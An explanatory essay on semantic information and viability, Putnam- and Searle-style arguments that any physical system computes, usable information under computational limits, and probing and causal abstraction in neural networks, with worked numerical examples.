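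We then wait for a time τ and measure viability, the system's "degree of existence". Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use

V = −H(X_τ),

where H(X_τ) is the entropy of the system's state at time τ. They choose low entropy because only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium. A system whose state could be almost anything is therefore very unlikely to be alive. The value of the information is

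ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled).

This shows how much the information matters in total, but not which part of it matters. Suppose a system has 1 bit of information about which of two places contains food, and 1,000 bits that make no difference to its survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the information partially, by merging some states of the environment so that the system can no longer distinguish them. They look for the partial scrambling that leaves the least mutual information without changing viability. The information that remains, here the 1 bit about food, is meaningful, and the rest is meaningless.

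### Five places to look for food

In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's worked example, an agent stands in the middle of a row of five locations. One of them, chosen at random, contains food. The agent moves towards a target, which is initially the food's true location. It eats if it is within one step of the food and dies if it goes five steps without eating.

The agent begins with log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits about the food. If the food is at location 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat at once, so it doesn't need to tell these three apart. The partial scrambling merges them and leaves three possibilities, with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The meaningful information is

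2 × 0.2 log₂(1/0.2) + 0.6 log₂(1/0.6) = 1.37 bits,

or about 60 per cent of the total.

Complete scrambling gives the agent a random target. It still eats if the food is in the middle three locations. If the food is at one end, it eats only if its target is one of the two locations at that end, so it misses the food three times in five. Its overall chance of starving is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The model assigns 100 bits of entropy to being dead, since there are many more ways to be dead than alive, so starvation lowers viability by about 24 bits on average. The full model, in which food can also spoil, gives a value of 22.1 bits.

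Kolchinsky and Wolpert also reverse the agent, so that it moves away from its target.

| | Moves towards the target | Moves away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Meaningful information | 1.37 bits | 1.37 bits |
| Value of the information | 22.1 bits | −13.7 bits |

The reversed agent would live longer if it had less information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat a negative value as misrepresentation, which Dretske's original definition could not allow. However, the reversed agent's target is still the true location of the food, and the mistake lies in what the agent does with that information. A negative value therefore does not distinguish false information from true information used wrongly.

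They also compare the value of information with the least energy needed to acquire it. At room temperature, acquiring one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the bit tells a system which of two places contains a hamburger with a million joules of usable energy, and the system has time to visit only one, the bit gains it half a million joules on average. The energy loss that Still and colleagues calculated for nostalgia is of the same order as the minimum for acquiring a bit, so a system that lives on such food gains far more by knowing where the food is than by avoiding that loss.

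The example concerns information the agent has from the start. For information acquired along the way, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use transfer entropy, which measures how much the environment's present state reveals about the system's next state beyond what the system's present state already does:

I(Yₜ; Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ).

Scrambling this flow and measuring the lost viability gives what they call observed semantic information. They propose it as a definition of observation, to distinguish a bacterium that senses food and swims towards it from two objects that merely become correlated through contact.

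### Foragers with noisy sensors

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the theory to a forager that burns fuel as it crosses a two-dimensional field. When it senses food within a distance R, it heads straight for it, and it can collect the food within a shorter distance r. Viability here is the forager's expected lifetime.

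To scramble the information, they added a random error to the direction in which the forager sets off. Suppose R is twice r. The forager can then be wrong by up to 30 degrees and still pass close enough to collect any food it senses. An error spread evenly over 30 degrees either way covers one sixth of a full circle, so each sighting supplies log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. In general, the threshold is

log₂ π − log₂ sin⁻¹(r/R).

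Sowinski and colleagues simulated 10,000 foragers at each of 200 levels of noise. Expected lifetime stayed almost constant while each sighting supplied more information than the threshold, and fell steeply once it supplied less. The threshold stayed the same when they changed the forager's speed or its way of searching.

Even a small sensor error makes the forager walk slightly further, which slightly shortens its life. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count information as meaningless only if scrambling it doesn't reduce viability at all, so under their definition every bit from the sensor would be meaningful. A perfect sensor supplies infinitely many bits, so this definition gives no useful number. Sowinski and colleagues get a finite number by allowing a small loss of viability.

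In the forager model, the value of an accurate sensor also depends heavily on how much food there is. If food is plentiful enough for the forager's speed, the forager finds enough by chance to be effectively immortal, even with a completely random sensor. A sensor that keeps a forager alive in a poor field therefore has almost no value in a rich one.

Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, report similar thresholds in models of a planet whose living things regulate it and in networks of coupled oscillators. They also describe a proposed experiment with molecules that copy themselves in a flow reactor, where conditions alternately favour different molecules. The mix of molecules left over from one period could act as a memory that helps the population grow in the next.

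*On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) measures viability as the probability that a system is in a chosen set of states, and measures information by channel capacity, the most information a channel can carry. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) leaves out survival. It bases a signal's meaning on the signal's statistics, such as how unpredictable it is and how much memory an agent needs to predict it as well as possible. This approach needs no definition of viability, but it cannot distinguish the 1 bit about food from the 1,000 bits that make no difference.

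### The map on the sunken ship

*Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* describes a ship that sinks before anyone steers by its accurate map. If the ship was certain to sink whatever its crew did, scrambling the map would change nothing, so the map would contain no semantic information.

But Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test applies to a population of ships, not to a single ship. Suppose one ship in a hundred sinks in a storm and the others use their maps to avoid rocks. Scrambling the maps would wreck many of the other ships, so the maps have value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert assign meaning to each state of a system. The sunken ship's map was in the same state as maps that saved other crews, so it had the same meaning even though nobody used it.

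Cartesian frames handle the ship differently. If the crew could have steered left or right according to the map, they could observe where the rocks were, whether or not they ever did so. If the storm comes, all of the crew's options lead to the same result, as with the meteor. Flint's robot vacuum might build a model of human psychology before acting on it. It would also count as observing facts about people if it could already make its choices depend on those facts.

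Knowledge that nobody needs for survival is harder to account for as semantic information. An astronomer's catalogue of distant galaxies may be accurate and in daily use, but scrambling it would not shorten her life unless her salary depends on it. Cartesian frames can account for the catalogue, because she can choose where to point her telescope based on its contents.

### Rocks, hurricanes and cameras

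A rock also persists, but it does not need information to do so. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine swapping rocks between fields and waiting a year. The swap hardly increases the number that crumble, so the rocks' information has almost no value. But if we move a bird that has hidden food in one forest to another forest, it can no longer find its food and is more likely to die within the year.

A hurricane, unlike a rock, needs a constant supply of energy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that it still has little semantic information, because a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm sea under cool air would be about as strong an hour later. This depends on the population of environments. If it also included cold seas, scrambling would put some hurricanes over them, where they would weaken. The match between hurricanes and warm water would then have value, even though hurricanes don't look for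 warm water.

The test also excludes most instruments. The goal-line cameras at Villa Park and the goalpost would have lasted just as long if the ball had been somewhere else, so on this definition neither observes the ball. We could include in the system the company that maintains the cameras, which might lose its contract if they stopped working, but then the observer is the company and its cameras together. Semantic information therefore explains the difference between a bird and a rock better than the difference between a camera and a post.

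### How long to wait and what to scramble

The value of information can appear and disappear as τ changes. After four steps, the agent in the row of five locations cannot yet have starved, so scrambling its target has done it little harm. After five, the loss from scrambling is 22.1 bits. Much later, even the well-informed agent has starved because it has eaten the only food, and the information has lost its value again. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that for people τ should lie between about a tenth of a second, the fastest reaction time, and a hundred years. That range covers both dodging a car and benefiting for decades from having learned to read, and the meaningful information may be quite different in the two cases.

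The amount also depends on how we scramble. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's partial scrambling can only merge states of the environment, but other methods are possible. Suppose the target is location 1 when the food is at 1, location 5 when the food is at 5, and 1 or 5 at random when the food is in the middle three. The agent always eats, although its target carries only 0.4 bit of information about the food. If viability is the chance of staying alive, then 0.4 bit is enough, rather than 1.37. Kolchinsky and Wolpert do not claim that their method is the only correct one, and they note that breaking a correlation may add or remove energy, so the test may change more than the information.

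Viability can be defined in more than one way. If it is defined as low entropy, a system can stay viable while becoming a different kind of thing, since a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy. Defining it as the probability of being in a viable state avoids this problem but requires a list of the viable states, which nobody can write even for a bacterium. Sowinski and colleagues present viability as arising from the system's own dynamics, unlike a goal that an observer assigns. Kolchinsky and Wolpert more cautiously say that the scientist chooses the viability function, though they hope it may be possible to derive one objectively.

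Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest making the other choices by searching for the division into system and environment, the time scale and the starting probabilities that give the most semantic information. Such a search might find agents automatically. It might also select the mixture of warm and cold seas that makes a hurricane's location valuable, and so count the hurricane as more of an agent than they intended.

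## An encrypted video: whether every system passes under some decoding

In Wolpert's example, a scientist who watches an encrypted video of a falling tree but cannot decrypt it does not observe the fall. Whether the encrypted file is itself a record of the fall is harder to say, because that depends on the cipher and on who may choose the decoding.

### Two ciphers

A one-time pad encrypts a file by combining it with a secret random key of the same length. Suppose the film is a single bit, 1 if the tree fell and 0 if it is still standing. A coin toss sets the key to 1 or 0. The encrypted bit is 1 if the film and the key differ, and 0 if they match.

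| Film | Key | Encrypted bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fallen) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (fallen) | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (standing) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (standing) | 1 | 1 |

The encrypted bit is 1 half the time whether or not the tree fell, so its mutual information with the tree is zero. No amount of computing power can recover the film from the file alone. The key alone reveals nothing about the film either, but the file and key together determine it.

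An ordinary cipher uses a short key, perhaps 128 bits, for a film of any length. The file and the key together give the film, so someone who has only the file is missing at most 128 bits. If the film contains a million bits of information, the file has at least 999,872 bits of mutual information with it. The scientist could extract them by trying every key until one produced a picture of a forest, but there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, and a computer trying a billion billion a second would need about ten trillion years. Unless someone finds a flaw in the cipher, the scientist is no better off than with the one-time pad.

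Mutual information therefore differs between two files that are equally useless to her. Wolpert's condition gives the same result for both, since her answers about the tree are unreliable in both cases. If we add a computer that holds the key, she can answer correctly in both.

With a one-time pad, some key turns the encrypted file into any given film of the right length. If we may choose the key after seeing the file, the same file is therefore a recording of the tree falling, of the tree standing and of a football match.

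### A wall that runs a word processor

The philosopher John Searle made a similar argument about computers in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* He said that under the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor. His reason was that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements has the same structure as the program.

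Hilary Putnam had given a more detailed argument in 1988, which *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out step by step. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state comes next. Suppose one has no inputs and alternates between two states, A and B. Putnam takes any ordinary object, such as a rock, and divides seven minutes of its existence into one-minute intervals. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can call all the states it passes through in the odd minutes A and all those in the even minutes B. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does. The same method works for any automaton without inputs.

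We can use it to make a clock forecast the weather. Suppose the clock's counter goes up by one every midnight, and we already know what the sky over Greenwich was like at noon on six days.

| Counter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon sky | Cloudy | Cloudy | Clear | Cloudy | Clear | Clear |

We decode 1, 2 and 4 as "cloudy" and 3, 5 and 6 as "clear". The counter's decoded reading at 11 o'clock then matched the noon weather on all six days. If we treat the six days as equally likely, the counter has 1 bit of mutual information with the weather, nearly twice as much as the dial that is right nine times in ten.

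We can't read off a forecast for day 7, because we have no label for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, the philosopher Jack Copeland objects that Putnam's mappings are made after the fact. In a genuine case, we fix the mapping first and then use it to find out something new. Here, whoever wrote the labels based them on the weather records, so the system did none of the forecasting.

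### If the weather had been different

There are 64 possible sequences of cloudy and clear skies over six days. The counter would have shown the same numbers in all of them, so our labels are right on all six days in only one. If all 64 are equally likely, the labels are right on three days out of six on average, which is no better than tossing a coin.

Chalmers makes the corresponding objection to Putnam. A system implements an automaton only if, were it in a physical state labelled A, it would go into one labelled B, however it had reached the first state. Putnam's labels describe only what the rock did in those seven minutes. A passing cloud might have sent the rock into a state with no label. The automaton may also have states that did not occur during the run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

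Chalmers then shows that this requirement is easy to meet. A system needs only a clock, which reliably steps through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The dial provides spare states for the parts of the automaton that the actual run did not reach. Our counter therefore implements a machine that prints six fixed forecasts. It fails as a forecaster because the machine has no connection with the weather. For prediction, we have to vary the thing predicted as well as the predictor's state.

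Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to be interesting. If we add inputs, the counter fails because it ignores them, but a system that only stores its inputs can pass. Suppose a strip of paper records whether a barometer is rising or falling, once an hour for a day. We can label each of the strip's 2²⁴ (about 17 million) possible states with the forecast an expert would give after seeing the readings it records. If the readings had been different, the strip would have been in a different state, and its label would still have been the expert's forecast.

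Chalmers' example is a machine that outputs zero whatever number it receives. If we add a dial and a record of its inputs, it also implements a machine that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs zero either way. He finds this counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it for automata of this type.

Chalmers's solution is to require that the automaton's state consist of several parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the automaton's rules specify. A false implementation is still possible if every part stores the previous states of all the parts. But with three parts, each record triples in length at every step, so after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length. He is satisfied that no realistic system could do this, though he admits that his definition should exclude it in principle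 and doesn't.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a limited period every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton, which is the series of states the automaton goes through on one particular run. This is a weaker claim than Putnam's. The six labels match a trace of the weather. That may matter in the dispute over whether minds are computations, but it isn't enough for prediction, because the counter would have gone through the same states in any weather.

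Other replies restrict the labels themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed in 2024 that a physical state must give exactly as much information about what the computation will do as its label does. Putnam's rock fails this test because its detailed state in the third minute reveals how much of the run is left, while the label A does not. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that new labels don't create independent outputs. If one state of a wall determines the next, it still does after both are renamed.

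Searle expected that a tighter definition of computation could avoid implying that a wall runs WordStar, but he thought this would miss the deeper problem, which is that physical states count as symbols only because someone treats them that way. Chalmers accepts that an observer can choose which of a system's many computations to describe, but denies that the observer decides whether the description is true.

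### How much work the decoder may do

Wolpert returned to these questions nearly two decades after he wrote about the tree. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, define when a physical system emulates an abstract machine. An encoding φ assigns to each state y of the machine a set of physical states, and these sets do not overlap. If f is the physical change over some period and g is the machine's change over the same period, the system emulates the machine if

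f(φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(y)) for every y.

In other words, we get a consistent result whether we encode the machine's state and let the physical system run, or let the machine run and then encode its new state. A counter emulates a machine that alternates between 0 and 1 if we read even numbers as 0 and odd numbers as 1. Our weather labels do not define a machine with two states, because "cloudy" leads to "cloudy" on day 1 and to "clear" on day 2. We can define a machine by giving each day its own state.

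Many systems emulate infinitely many machines under this definition. Wolpert and Korbel therefore want to rule out encoders and decoders that do the computing themselves, a condition they say researchers very often impose but almost never state. Suppose we want a machine that finds the smaller prime factor of 8,051. An unchanging sheet of paper would qualify if it had "8,051" written on it and the decoder could factorise numbers, or if it had "83" written on it and the encoder could factorise them.

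A natural remedy is to require the encoder and decoder to run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. This would exclude the factorising decoder for large numbers, unless there is a fast way to factorise. But Wolpert and Korbel note that if the machine itself can do more than a polynomial-time computer, we may want to allow the encoder and decoder the same power. They suggest requiring only that a polynomial-time calculation can reduce the encoder's or decoder's task to the machine's own.

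A time limit does not remove every cheat. Looking up six labels takes almost no time, and a decoder with the right 128-bit key built in decrypts the film quickly. Limiting the decoder's length helps with the counter. If the weather has no pattern, a decoder for 1,000 days needs about 1,000 bits, as many as the weather record, while the rule "low pressure means cloud" stays the same length for any number of days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposal of this kind by Tyler Millhouse, who prefers mappings that a short program can produce. A length limit does not help with the encrypted film, because a 128-bit key is very short compared with a film.

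### Information that an observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the limit on the observer. Let V be the set of prediction rules that an observer is able to use. The usable information that X gives about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average uncertainty about Y that any rule in V achieves when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it achieves without seeing X. If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information.

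Suppose an observer has both the encrypted bit and the key from the one-time pad, but can only estimate the chance that the tree fell by giving each bit a weight and adding them up. The tree fell if the two bits differ, but no weighted sum can represent that rule, so the observer's best estimate is always 50 per cent. The pair of bits has 1 bit of mutual information with the tree but no usable information. If a computer adds a third bit that shows whether the first two differ, the usable information rises to 1 bit.

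Processing can therefore increase usable information, although it can never increase mutual information. This removes one of the difficulties Flint met, since working out the factors of 8,051 now counts as a gain. Usable information also depends on direction, because predicting the product from the factors is much easier than predicting the factors from the product.

Whether the encrypted film counts as usable depends on what we put in V. If a camera always uses the same key and V contains every fast program, V contains the decryption program with that key built in. Under the definition, the observer uses the best rule in V, whether or not she could find it, so the film counts as usable. To get the intuitive answer, that the film isn't usable without the key, we have to choose a V that leaves that program out.

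The counter does not have this problem, because if the weather is independent of the counter, the usable information is zero for every V. It seemed to be 1 bit only because we estimated it from the same six days we used to write the labels. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on this estimation error that tightens with more data and loosens with a more flexible V.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) divides the information in data into the structure that a program can find within a time limit and the remainder, which still looks random. A well-encrypted film of a forest would fall almost entirely into the remainder, however orderly the forest was.

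### The person who encodes and decodes

*When does a physical system compute?* (2013), by Horsman and colleagues, defines physical computing as the use of a physical system to predict the result of an abstract calculation, so it requires a user. To add the binary numbers 01 and 10, for example, the user encodes them as physical states of a device, lets the device run, and decodes its final state as 11. *Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing* (2015) adds that computing requires a good theory of how the device behaves, so that the user can trust the answer when she doesn't already know it.

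The counter fails this test because nobody can learn anything about the weather from it. The encrypted film passes for someone with the key but not for the scientist. *When does a control system compute?* (2026) describes how engineers debug a device to make the physical and abstract results agree to within a tolerance. This includes checking how they encode the input and represent the output, so a decoding can turn out to be wrong.

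The requirement fits machines that people build better than it fits brains or cells, which come with no documented decoding. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) bases the distinction on the system itself. Some of the system's parts must reliably stand for abstract states, and its physical processes must preserve the transitions between those states. A rock lacks this organisation, although its state carries traces of the forces that have acted on it.

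Wolpert and Korbel suggest studying the computer together with the physical systems that supply its input and read its output. That would leave much less freedom in choosing a decoding, because the decoder would have to be a real physical system and could not change to suit the answer. Wolpert already treats the scientist as part of the device, like the rock's reader.

### Probes in neural networks

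Researchers who study artificial neural networks also have to choose a decoder. They call such decoders probes, and the regressions that recovered belief states from transformers are examples. Wolpert uses the same word for yes-or-no questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that an accurate probe does not show that the network relies on the information the probe recovers.

To find out whether a network uses the information a probe can decode, researchers change the activations and check whether the network's answer changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) did this with vision transformers that count objects in pictures. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but altering those parts had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, a probe read the count poorly from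 the corresponding parts, yet altering them did change the answer. Poor decoding is therefore not evidence that a network doesn't use the information.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, distinguishes three claims:

- Weak decodability: a probe works on new data of the kind it was trained on.
- Strong decodability: the same probe still works when researchers systematically alter the inputs.
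- Steerability: editing the signal in the activations changes what the robot does.

The counter with its six labels doesn't even reach the first level, since the labels fail on day 7. The strip of barometer readings could reach the second level, but neither reaches the third, because nothing depends on what they show.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) explains one way a probe can go wrong. In a finite sample, an activation direction that the network does not use will still have a small accidental covariance with the variable. When directions are uncorrelated with one another, ordinary regression gives each one a weight equal to its covariance with the variable divided by its own variance. Suppose a direction that the network uses has a covariance of 0.9 and a variance of 1, and an unused one has a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. The weights are 0.9 and 10, so the probe points mostly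 in the unused direction. Ridge regression adds a penalty to each variance. With a penalty of 0.1, the weights become 0.82 and 0.01. In the paper's experiments, ridge probes pointed in nearly the same directions as those found by intervening on the network.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) turns Chalmers' demand into a general test. A network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects, after translation, as the matching interventions on the algorithm. One example is a network that receives four bits and reports whether the statements "the first two bits are equal" and "the last two bits are equal" are both true or both false. Suppose both are true, so the answer is "yes". If we replace the activations for the first pair with those from a pair of unequal bits, the answer should become "no".

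Interventions don't remove the problem of free decoding, however, because someone still has to choose the translation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any translation is allowed, practically any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for it. Their main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still produce every output.

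Their experiments went further than the theorem. The network read sentences in which two people meet and one gives something to the other, and had to name the recipient. With a flexible enough translation, language models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm in 100 per cent of interventions, even though they could not do the task. The researchers measured this on examples they had not used to fit the translation, so testing on new data of the same kind did not expose the problem. The translation was a neural network with several layers and could do the task itself.

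The random models no longer pass if only linear translations are allowed. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complex a translation may be, but they did find that the required complexity changes with training. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer translation worked almost perfectly from the start. Translations with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and linear ones became nearly perfect only once training was complete.
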